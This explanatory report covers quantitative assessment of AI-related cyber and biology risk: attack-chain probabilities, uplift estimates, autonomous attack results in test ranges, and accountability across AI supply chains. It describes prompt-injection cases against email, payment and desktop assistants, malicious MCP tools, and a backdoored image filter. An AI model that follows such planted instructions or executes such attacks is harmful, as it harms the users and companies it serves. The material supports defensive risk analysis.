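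Any of these models will become outdated as attackers and defenders adapt, which sometimes happens during a single attack. Jackson and colleagues describe most AI risk models as snapshots of one attack against one set of defences. An assessor can model how each side adapts, but this adds many uncertain parameters. The alternative is to keep the model simple and update it often, which seems better for a company that can rerun its tests but has no data on how attackers make decisions.

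### The objection from systems theory

Some safety researchers reject the chain as a model of accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where trouble spreads too fast for people to step in. Adding safeguards can increase the danger, because each one is another part that interacts with the rest. The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people and devices that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, often because they rely on wrong information about its state. This can happen even when every component works as designed. In Leveson's view, a chain of events describes what happened but omits the conditions that made it possible.

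Wishart and colleagues repeat the US nuclear regulator's warning that naming a single cause for a failure is "often too simplistic". In the regulator's example, damp air causes a pump to fail, but the damp came from a steam leak and reached the pump because maintenance staff had not sealed its cabinet.

The Cline attack supports Leveson on how the harm became possible. GitHub's cache and npm's token check both worked as intended, but Cline's staff wrongly believed they had revoked the exposed token, which is the kind of false picture Leveson describes. An analyst using Leveson's approach would ask how the staff would know that each protective action had worked, and would therefore test the old token.

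The chain works better once someone has found these conditions, since the Cline tree could include both the shared cache and the staff's mistake. So the objection applies more to how assessors look for links than to how they use them. But Cline is a favourable case for the chain, because events always look like a sequence in hindsight.

Feedback is harder to include. Suppose the company tightens the e-mail filter and halves its miss rate from 0.2 to 0.1. The stricter filter also blocks genuine messages, and annoyed employees persuade the IT department to give more assistants permission to send files outside. If the chance of meeting an open permission rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the figure per attempt rises from 0.0003 to 0.00045. Multiplying the links gives the correct figure both before and after these changes, but it can't predict that tightening the filter will lead to more open permissions.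 Bayesian networks don't solve this by themselves because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the standard kind cannot represent loops.

### Results that survive an adaptive attacker

A chain model can still give an upper limit on the probability that a known route succeeds, without predicting what attackers will do. The assessor sets the probability of every link that an attacker could retry or work around to 1 and keeps the original estimates only for links that no listed method can change. For the e-mail assistant, a patient attacker might eventually get a message through, fool the model, find a format the filter misses and pick a moment when nobody is watching. Only the permission link keeps its estimate, so the limit is 0.3 however many e-mails the attacker sends.

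Analysts can also use the model to check whether one defence is at least as good as another against every method on the list. Decoding files does not meet this standard when compared with the tighter rules, because the rules work better on plain documents. Preferring decoding therefore depends on the attacker being able to switch methods. Blocking all outgoing files is at least as good as the tighter rules against both methods, because neither can then send anything.

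Checking a fixed link is often more useful than refining the other estimates. If the company checks its settings and finds that the assistant cannot send anything outside, the limit on this route falls from 0.3 to zero and stays there until somebody changes the permission or finds another way for the assistant to pass information out.

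## Assessing a model that helps the attacker

When a criminal uses an AI model as a tool, the assessor has to ask how much the model's help raises the number of attacks, the share that succeed or the damage each successful attack does, rather than how often the model fails.

Uplift is the difference between two estimates of the same risk, with and without AI. The estimate without AI, called the baseline, covers a stated group of attackers who have no useful AI but can still use search engines, ready-made hacking tools and each other's help. Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which can hide its size. AI that doubles a $1 million risk adds $1 million, while AI that raises a $100 million risk by 10% adds $10 million. A bottleneck is a step that holds attackers back because they usually fail at it or it takes much of their time and money.

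### The same skill in two attacks

Suppose an AI model can write working attack code for a software flaw 95% of the time, and two criminal groups use it to steal data. One group exploits an old flaw for which anyone can download attack code, and the other exploits a flaw in specialist software for which no attack code is public.

| Step | Old flaw, without AI | Old flaw, with AI | Specialist software, without AI | Specialist software, with AI |
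|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a company with the flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Get working attack code | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Take control of the network | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copy the data out before anyone reacts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Whole attack | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.342 |

Without AI, each group succeeds 18 times in 1,000 attempts. With AI, the group using the old flaw succeeds 19 times and the other group 342 times. The model would get the same score on a code-writing test in both cases.

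Because the probabilities multiply, raising one step's chance of success from p to 1 multiplies the success rate of the whole attack by 1/p. Perfect help at a step that already works 90% of the time raises the attack's success rate by 11%, while the same help at a step that works 5% of the time makes success 20 times as likely. Once the second group has its code, the bottleneck moves to finding a company to attack, and an even better code-writing model could raise the success rate by only about 5%.

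An easy step can still be slow. Suppose the group using the old flaw spends 40 hours on each attempt, 30 of them adapting the code. If AI cut those 30 hours to two, each attempt would take 12 hours, and the group could make 3.3 times as many. Its success rate per attempt would hardly change, but it would steal data more than three times as often.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind based the method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) on the cost of carrying out an attack. Some stages of complex attacks used to be too expensive for all but well-funded groups, and the researchers worry that AI will make those stages cheap. They chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware, using the 12,000 cases of attempted AI misuse mentioned earlier and records of other attacks, and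 divided each type into the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain.

Ten security specialists at Google estimated the cost of 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach, to find the expensive stages. For each stage, they judged how many days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat it without AI, and what equipment and services would cost. The team converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. It calls a stage a bottleneck if that stage accounts for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

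On average, preparing the tools for the attack accounted for 36% of the cost, researching the target for 19%, and installing malware on the victim's machines for only 3%. These shares limit how much AI can save on each step. An attacker who got the tools for free could mount about 60% more attacks on the same budget, while free malware installation would allow only about 3% more.

Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and 6% of the time at exploiting flaws. Far stronger models have replaced it, so the scores are out of date. They still pointed to a gap in test design, because most evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws while the model was more useful for avoiding detection.

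The framework is meant to produce a score for how much AI cuts an attacker's costs. The published results include only success rates and a heat map of possible savings, because a solved challenge does not show how many days a real attacker would save. The cost shares are also specific to unusually damaging attacks and highly paid staff, so they would be different for a small gang that rents its malware.

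### The SaferAI method

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, estimate probabilities more than costs. They think that probabilities can reveal bottlenecks just as well and may suit more kinds of risk. Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. **Build a risk model for each scenario.** It has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
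3. **Estimate the baseline.** The sources are crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and an outside expert reviews the result.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** These are usually benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks.
5. **Estimate uplift.** Experts say what each factor would become if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
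6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation produces a range for the total annual damage.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split the probability of success by tactic, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions under 14 aims, such as getting in or moving between machines. Their indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to find.

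A Bayesian network joins the parts. The other factors depend on the benchmark scores, so entering a higher score can change the number of attackers, their success at several tactics and the damage all at once. An assessor can also enter a score for an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Each run of the simulation draws every value from one expert's estimates, so that expert's general optimism or pessimism stays in the result. Mixing experts within a run would average it out.

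Experts estimate the probability of success at each tactic, given success at the one before. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, provided attackers can reach a tactic only by succeeding at all the earlier ones. This is roughly true of most break-ins, though the catalogue's tactics have no fixed order and attackers may repeat some.

### The ransomware model for small companies

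Murray and colleagues publish one baseline in full. It covers criminal groups of about ten people that attack companies with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The groups get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

To count such groups, Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminal "affiliates" that use other people's ransomware, and assume that 200 of these are organised groups with the necessary skill. They estimate that 40% of the 200 target companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten, with a range from one to 40.

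The figure of 200 attempts per group per year is a compromise between three estimates: 150 based on staff time, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the need for a steady income. The two higher estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, they would be about 550 and 625, so 200 may be too low.

The success rate comes from the tactics below. The right-hand column shows how many times more often the whole attack would succeed if AI made the tactic in that row certain to work.

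| Tactic | What the attacker achieves | Baseline success | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and resource development | Finds a target and gets the tools | 100% | None |
| Initial access | Gets into one machine | 60% | 1.67 times |
| Execution | Runs their own code | 50% | 2.00 times |
| Privilege escalation | Gains an administrator's powers | 70% | 1.43 times |
| Discovery | Learns the layout of the network | 85% | 1.18 times |
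| Lateral movement | Reaches other machines | 65% | 1.54 times |
| Collection | Gathers valuable data | 90% | 1.11 times |
| Command and control | Keeps in contact with the malware | 90% | 1.11 times |
| Exfiltration | Copies the data out | 85% | 1.18 times |
| Impact | Encrypts files and stops the business | 80% | 1.25 times |

A successful attack costs about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the other $165,000 is the average ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. The baseline is then

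10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Unlike the attack on specialist software, this one has no severe bottleneck. Perfect help with execution, the hardest tactic, would only double the damage. Perfect help with every tactic would multiply it by about 16, because 1/0.064 is 15.6. The numbers of groups and attempts have no such limit.

Murray and colleagues check the baseline against known ransom payments. Their figures imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for these ten groups. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per head, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the check doesn't cover the rest, which is recovery costs.

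The estimates with AI are far less certain. For AI at the level of October 2025, the simulation's most likely total is $103 million, and 90% of its results lie between $9 million and $1.75 billion. For AI that solves every benchmark task, the most likely total is $196 million and the 90% range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, whereas the baseline of $102 million is a simple product, so the $1 million difference between them isn't a measure of how much AI added.

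### Findings from nine scenarios

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, but they estimated uplift only for the small-company ransomware scenario. Even that took 50 estimates from each expert, followed by a discussion and a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts.

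In seven scenarios, AI at the October 2025 level raised the expected damage. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personal messages. The estimates fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Part of the fall is an artefact, because the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

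None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the scenarios. The paper's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics AI helps most, and its detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. These five are the only tactics with baselines below 85% in the ransomware model, and Murray and colleagues did not ask for new estimates for the others, to save time. The list therefore partly reflects which questions they asked, although tactics that already work nearly every time could not have gained much.

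Comparing the human and simulated experts on the ransomware model shows how much the other eight scenarios depend on the simulation. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less damage from a stronger AI than from a weaker one, although they were told that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could.

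The humans were not consistent either. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Neither group is known to be right, because there is no record of real losses to compare their answers against.

Murray and colleagues suggest using the numbers to compare risks and advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Comparisons can also be wrong, because the simulated experts may underestimate quantities more in one scenario than in another, which can put the scenarios in the wrong order. The risk models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI.

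The October 2025 column is now badly out of date. At that time, the best AI solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs similar tests, estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task leading models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that pace, the length would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already beaten the trend by May 2026. The estimates for AI that solves every task are probably a better guide to the present. Once AI does solve every task, the experts will need harder tests to base their estimates on.

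### When a model attempts the whole attack

So far AI has helped at separate steps, but AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a long attack alone. It runs these tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

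The table's first two results come from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The Mythos Preview results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the July results come from a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI (2026). The results for a harder range, Zero Energy, come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, and the token limit caps how much a model can read and write during an attempt.

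| Model | Range and token limit | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The Last Ones, 10 million | 1.7 of 32 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones, 10 million | 9.8 of 32 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones, 100 million | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The Last Ones, 100 million | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models (July 2026) | The Last Ones, 100 million | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
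| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | – | 12 of 12 |

Small gains in reliability at each step greatly improve a model's chance of completing a 32-step attack. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to complete three attacks in ten, and about 99% to complete seven in ten. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million also improved performance by up to 59%, and required no extra skill from the person running the attack.

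The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no active defenders or defensive software, it doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the two Astra models had to find their own. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, and all twelve were on the same network. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities, not what a customer can get them to do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

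An assessor can treat safeguards as one more link in the chain and estimate the probability that the attacker gets past them. That probability is close to 1 for Kimi K3, because its developer planned to release the model for anyone to download and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment.

As in the injection tests, the software around the model affects the results. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A weak result for a bare model is therefore poor evidence that the model adds little risk, because an attacker can build or copy a better harness.

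At some point it makes more sense to treat the AI as the attacker than as help at one link. A practical test is whether it can get from a first foothold to the harm without human intervention, often enough for testers to measure its success rate directly. If it can, the assessor can use that rate instead of separate estimates for each tactic. The assessor then doesn't have to work out how the tactics depend on each other, which matters more when the same model performs them all.

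In the ransomware model, the eight tactics after initial access have a combined success rate of about 11%. If an AI completed them in seven attempts out of ten, as the best model did on The Last Ones in July, the success rate for the whole attack would rise from 6.4% to 42%. The companies in the ransomware model have antivirus software and backups, and some have monitoring. The 42% is therefore not a forecast, and it depends heavily on whether those defences stop an AI as often as they stop a person.

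The number of attempts could change even more. Murray and colleagues based their figure of 150 on six people who spend about five working days on each attempt, then halved the result to allow for delays and management. If AI cut the human work to half a day, the same six people could make ten times as many attempts. The simulated experts' most likely figures were much lower, at 215 attempts for AI in October 2025 and 250 for AI that solves every benchmark task, because they thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold the groups back. Those limits are real, but both estimates predate any AI that could complete The Last Ones, so this factor most needs a new estimate.

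The tests don't cover some steps, including negotiating with victims and laundering the money. If AI makes the break-in cheap and reliable, these steps may become the new bottlenecks. Ratios also don't work when AI lets amateurs attempt attacks that were previously beyond them, because the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For such attacks, the assessor has to estimate the added damage in dollars.

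Attackers have already handed most of the work in real operations to AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a late 2025 Anthropic report of a large espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. In such a campaign, a person still handles some links in the chain, such as choosing the target and deciding what to do with the stolen data.

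### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology offers a different kind of evidence, because researchers can compare people who have AI with people who don't. Unlike hacking, biology also requires manual work, which most studies have not tested. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, all done at a computer. Laboratory studies in 2025 were short or had ten or fewer participants.

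*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use leading AI models as well, with safety classifiers switched off.

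The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest on one task where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a relative gain of about a quarter. This gain did not lead to more people completing the whole workflow, because most people in both groups failed at other tasks. On one of those tasks, the models often gave wrong answers.

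The result does not rule out uplift from AI, because only nine people completed the workflow. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is less reliable than a planned result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

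A trial that could reliably detect a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. Counting the steps people reach takes fewer participants but measures only progress towards the harm. If a later step stops nearly everyone, people can get further with AI and still not finish more often. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't directly estimate what current models would add.

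## Assessing a chain that several organisations own

In the earlier calculations, the company that runs the accounts assistant could test every link itself, but real companies buy most of their links from other firms. Suppose this one rents the model from a developer, the payment tool from a payments firm and the inbox from an email provider. The developer can measure how often the model obeys planted instructions, but doesn't know that this customer has connected it to a bank account. The company knows what the assistant may pay and which clerk reviews new payees, but not which attacks succeeded in the developer's tests. The payments firm receives a valid request from the company's account and can't tell whether a clerk, the model or a criminal wrote it.

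The loss calculation needs evidence from both the developer and the company. The developer has the best evidence for P(failure), and the company has most of the evidence for P(harm given failure) and severity. If they don't share it, each has to guess the other's figures, and each may believe the other has already dealt with the dangerous link.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and chose, because he thought the usual answers, blaming either the people at the top or the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists it as one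 of her four barriers to accountability. The others are developers who dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people who blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that Nissenbaum's many hands, which could all belong to one company, now often belong to several. Each company keeps control of its own part and rents it to the others. For example, a university may buy exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's face recognition. The university knows the seller and perhaps the seller's own suppliers, but probably nobody further up the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". Suppliers also keep updating their models, so the chain can change without warning, and customers may be unable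 to reassess the new versions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers still have relatively little documentation of which organisations supply which.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess the risk reliably, so risk management is arguably the wrong approach. This is convincing for a developer with thousands of customers, which can't foresee every use of its model, but less so for one customer assessing one harm. The accounts company can still get an upper limit on its loss by giving every link it can't see a probability of 1. The limit may be too high to be useful, but the company then knows which supplier's information would lower it.

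People who build AI systems often assume that somebody else is handling the harm. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners, most of whom acknowledged possible harms but saw dealing with them as someone else's job. One engineer, who had built a machine translation demo from existing open-source parts, did not take full responsibility for those parts and expected the client who deployed the service to deal with biased translations. A researcher further from the end user compared their work to building machines that make pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels.

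The study recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts and referrals, so it can't show how common these attitudes are, but it does explain how a link can go unchecked without anyone being careless. The translation engineer's client might have assumed, just as reasonably, that the engineer had tested for bias. An assessor can look for links that nobody tests by asking the people on both sides of each handover who does the testing, and noting where each side names the other.

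### What each party writes down

Carmakers have a long-established way of using parts that were designed without knowing which car they would go in. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A chipmaker can't know the real safety requirements of every car that might use its processor, so it writes down the requirements and operating conditions it assumes and develops the chip to meet them. For example, it might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. The carmaker later checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the chip, change the car or show that the difference is harmless.

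AI suppliers can copy this arrangement, with some changes. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't cover attackers who search for false assumptions. ISO/SAE 21434, a companion standard on vehicle cybersecurity, also allows suppliers to develop components based on assumptions. A rented model may change every few months, unlike a chip already in a car. Carmakers can negotiate with their suppliers, but small customers of AI services typically get what Cobbe and colleagues call "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts. These customers can still write down their assumptions about the supplier, even if the supplier does not sign off on them.

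For an AI attack chain, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Each party lists the links it owns and names a person who answers questions about them.
2. For each link, it states what it guarantees, with the version, the settings, the test and the number of attempts.
3. It states what it assumes about the other parties, in terms that they can check and find true or false.
4. It lists the changes it will announce, and how far ahead.
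5. The party that uses the link marks every assumption as met, unmet or unknown. Until somebody fixes an unmet or unknown one, the guarantee that rests on it earns no credit in the calculation.
6. That party then writes its own statement for the next one along.

An announcement helps only if its readers can tell that it affects them. GitHub announced the cache change that made the Cline attack easier, but described it as a performance matter. A supplier that records its customers' assumptions can, when it announces a change, also say which assumption the change will break.

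Some suppliers, and certainly malicious ones, will not announce a change. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency examines the most widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The agency warns that a tool provider can often change what an approved tool does or which data it reaches without asking for approval again. In one demonstration, a malicious tool showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The AI application then leaked the user's WhatsApp messages, although the WhatsApp tool itself was genuine. A deployer (the organisation that puts a model to use) should therefore store a copy of every approved tool description and block a tool if its description changes.

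### Passing results along without opening the system

Suppliers often refuse to reveal how their systems work. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) proposes a vocabulary for assessing these systems anyway. A supplier states what an attacker could do to each asset, meaning anything valuable that needs protection, rather than describing weaknesses. The paper defines eight types of AI asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and the model's parameters, and nine capabilities an attacker might have over each. Four capabilities concern reading, four concern writing, and the last is the ability to withhold the asset from its users.

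Two of the write capabilities matter most for prompt injection. An attacker who can "contribute" to an asset can add to it without reading the rest, as a stranger does by sending an invoice to an AI assistant. An attacker who can "influence" an asset can change it only through something it depends on. Capabilities usually weaken from one asset to the next. For example, someone who can freely rewrite a tool's description can contribute to the model's input, which contains that description, and can therefore influence the model's output.

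Assessors can break an attack down into the capabilities it requires. To exploit a backdoor in an image filter, for example, an attacker must contribute training data that teaches the filter to treat a hidden pattern as a sign of a harmless image, and then make limited changes to submitted images so that they contain the pattern. The attack fails if the attacker lacks either capability. A company that bought the filter can't inspect the training, but it can ask the supplier whether outsiders could contribute to the data, and it can check the submitted images itself.

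If the supplier does not answer, the company has to justify its own assumption. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept three kinds of support: records of where the asset came from, the producer's reputation, and features of the asset itself, such as wide use and published research on it. A signed record of the training data is stronger support than a famous name because it bears directly on whether an outsider could have altered the data. Many users may have examined a widely used model, or each may have assumed that others had. Recording the kind of support next to each assumption would help a later reader see which ones rest on reputation alone.

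Their method classifies an attack as possible or impossible, without giving probabilities. They illustrate it with two worked examples from their own analysis but don't test whether it finds attacks that other methods miss. It is useful here because it gives two companies a common language for the boundary between them. An assessor can use it to decide which links exist, then estimate the probability of each in the usual way.

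### A sample statement and its use

The invented developer of a model called Larch might give its customers this statement.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Covers | Larch 3.1 on the developer's own service, with its injection filter on |
| Guarantee | In October, testers hid payment instructions in typed documents in 60 office scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Larch requested the attacker's payment at least once in 3 scenarios (5%) |
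| Assumption 1 | A check outside the model examines every payment request before money moves |
| Assumption 2 | No attacker gets more than ten attempts |
| Assumption 3 | The deployer has approved every tool description that the model reads |
| Not covered | Instructions hidden in images; anything a tool does after it receives a request |
| Changes announced | New versions, new default settings and changes to the filter, 30 days ahead; any attack found to beat the stated rate, within three days |
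| Disputed reports | A written answer within 14 days, naming the assumption that the reported attack breaks |

The company that runs the accounts assistant compares the statement with its own system.

| Part | What the company finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | Met. A rule compares every account number with supplier records | Keeps the forced-failure result, in which 10% of bad requests got through |
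| Assumption 2 | Unmet. Anybody can send any number of invoices | Admits only registered senders, and has a clerk handle each sender's invoices after the tenth in a year |
| Assumption 3 | Unknown. The payments firm supplies the tool description and can change it | Stores the approved description and blocks the tool if it changes |
| Not covered | A quarter of invoices are scanned images | Has a clerk handle them instead of the assistant |

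Before these changes, the company couldn't use the developer's 5%. Scanned invoices alone would have prevented it, because a criminal can choose to send a scan every time, even though scans make up only a quarter of the post. The company would have had to assume that Larch obeyed all 400 malicious invoices a year, which gives the expected loss of $200,000 calculated earlier.

Suppose that after the changes, the 400 malicious invoices come from 40 senders, ten from each. At the developer's 5% rate, about two senders would find an attack that works. If the company cautiously assumes that Larch follows the malicious instructions in all ten invoices from each of them, it faces 20 bad payment requests, of which two get through, for an expected loss of $10,000. The 5% comes from three failures in 60 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, the expected loss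 would be $28,000. Both figures also assume that real criminals are no better than the developer's testers. If criminals might be better, the company can ask the developer for results from a stronger attacker, which is a much narrower request than asking whether the model is safe.

The company then writes a statement for the payments firm. It doesn't need to disclose its prompts or name its model. It can state that its software prepares payment requests from text written partly by outsiders, so an outsider may influence the payee and the amount. The payments firm then knows that a valid login no longer shows that an employee chose the payee. It might then require a second confirmation, outside the software, for every new account number.

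### Reports that each party passes to another

A vulnerability report can go unaddressed when each organisation says the weakness is somebody else's responsibility. Two such disputes in 2026 concerned software Anthropic had created. In both, most of what is publicly known about the company's reasons comes from replies quoted by others.

In February the security company LayerX described an attack on extensions for Claude Desktop, which connect Anthropic's desktop assistant to other programs. The attacker puts instructions in a calendar event. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the user asks Claude to check recent events and "take care of it". Claude treats this request as permission to follow the attacker's instructions, and the attacker's code runs on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions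 Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10 and reports that Anthropic decided not to fix it at that time.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was outside its current threat model, the set of attacks the product is meant to resist. Filae's *On the Threat Model* (2026) quotes a longer extract, in which Anthropic describes the feature as "a local development tool that operates within the user's own environment". On this view, people who install an extension choose what it may do and are responsible for the result. The Decoder quotes LayerX researcher Roy Paz arguing that "a calendar event should never be able to compromise an endpoint", meaning a user's computer or other device.

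The danger comes from combining the extensions. One that reads a calendar is nearly harmless alone, and one that runs commands is doing its job. Neither extension's maker knows what else the user has installed. Only the user and the maker of the application that joins the extensions can see both, and few users would guess that text in a calendar could trigger commands. Anthropic has a point that the user gave each extension its powers, and no change to the model is likely to stop injections completely. But Anthropic was better placed than the user to break the link, for instance by requiring confirmation before a command that follows outside text. This would mean more interruptions for people who installed the assistant to avoid them.

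The April dispute involved more companies. Anthropic released MCP, the Model Context Protocol, as an open standard in 2024. In its local mode, called stdio, an AI application starts a tool by running a command on the same computer. An outsider who can change the application's settings can choose that command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the company's researchers used this to run commands on six live platforms. They asked Anthropic to restrict the permitted commands in its official development kits, so that every product built with the kits would inherit the protection. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected".

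OX mainly argued that one change at the source would be more efficient than separate repairs by every developer downstream. Those separate repairs seem to have been going slowly, since only three of the ten affected products OX listed had patches when it published. OX also sells protection against the flaw, and its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations should be treated with caution. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* notes that nobody has verified OX's figure of 150 million downloads and that automated systems inflate such counts.

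According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic told OX that the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, replied that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record, and that the rest of its position comes from OX. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, explains that the suppliers defend the design as flexible, because a universal standard would be less useful if it limited which programs developers could run. The security company ARMO added that starting a tool this way is no more dangerous than installing any other package from the internet.

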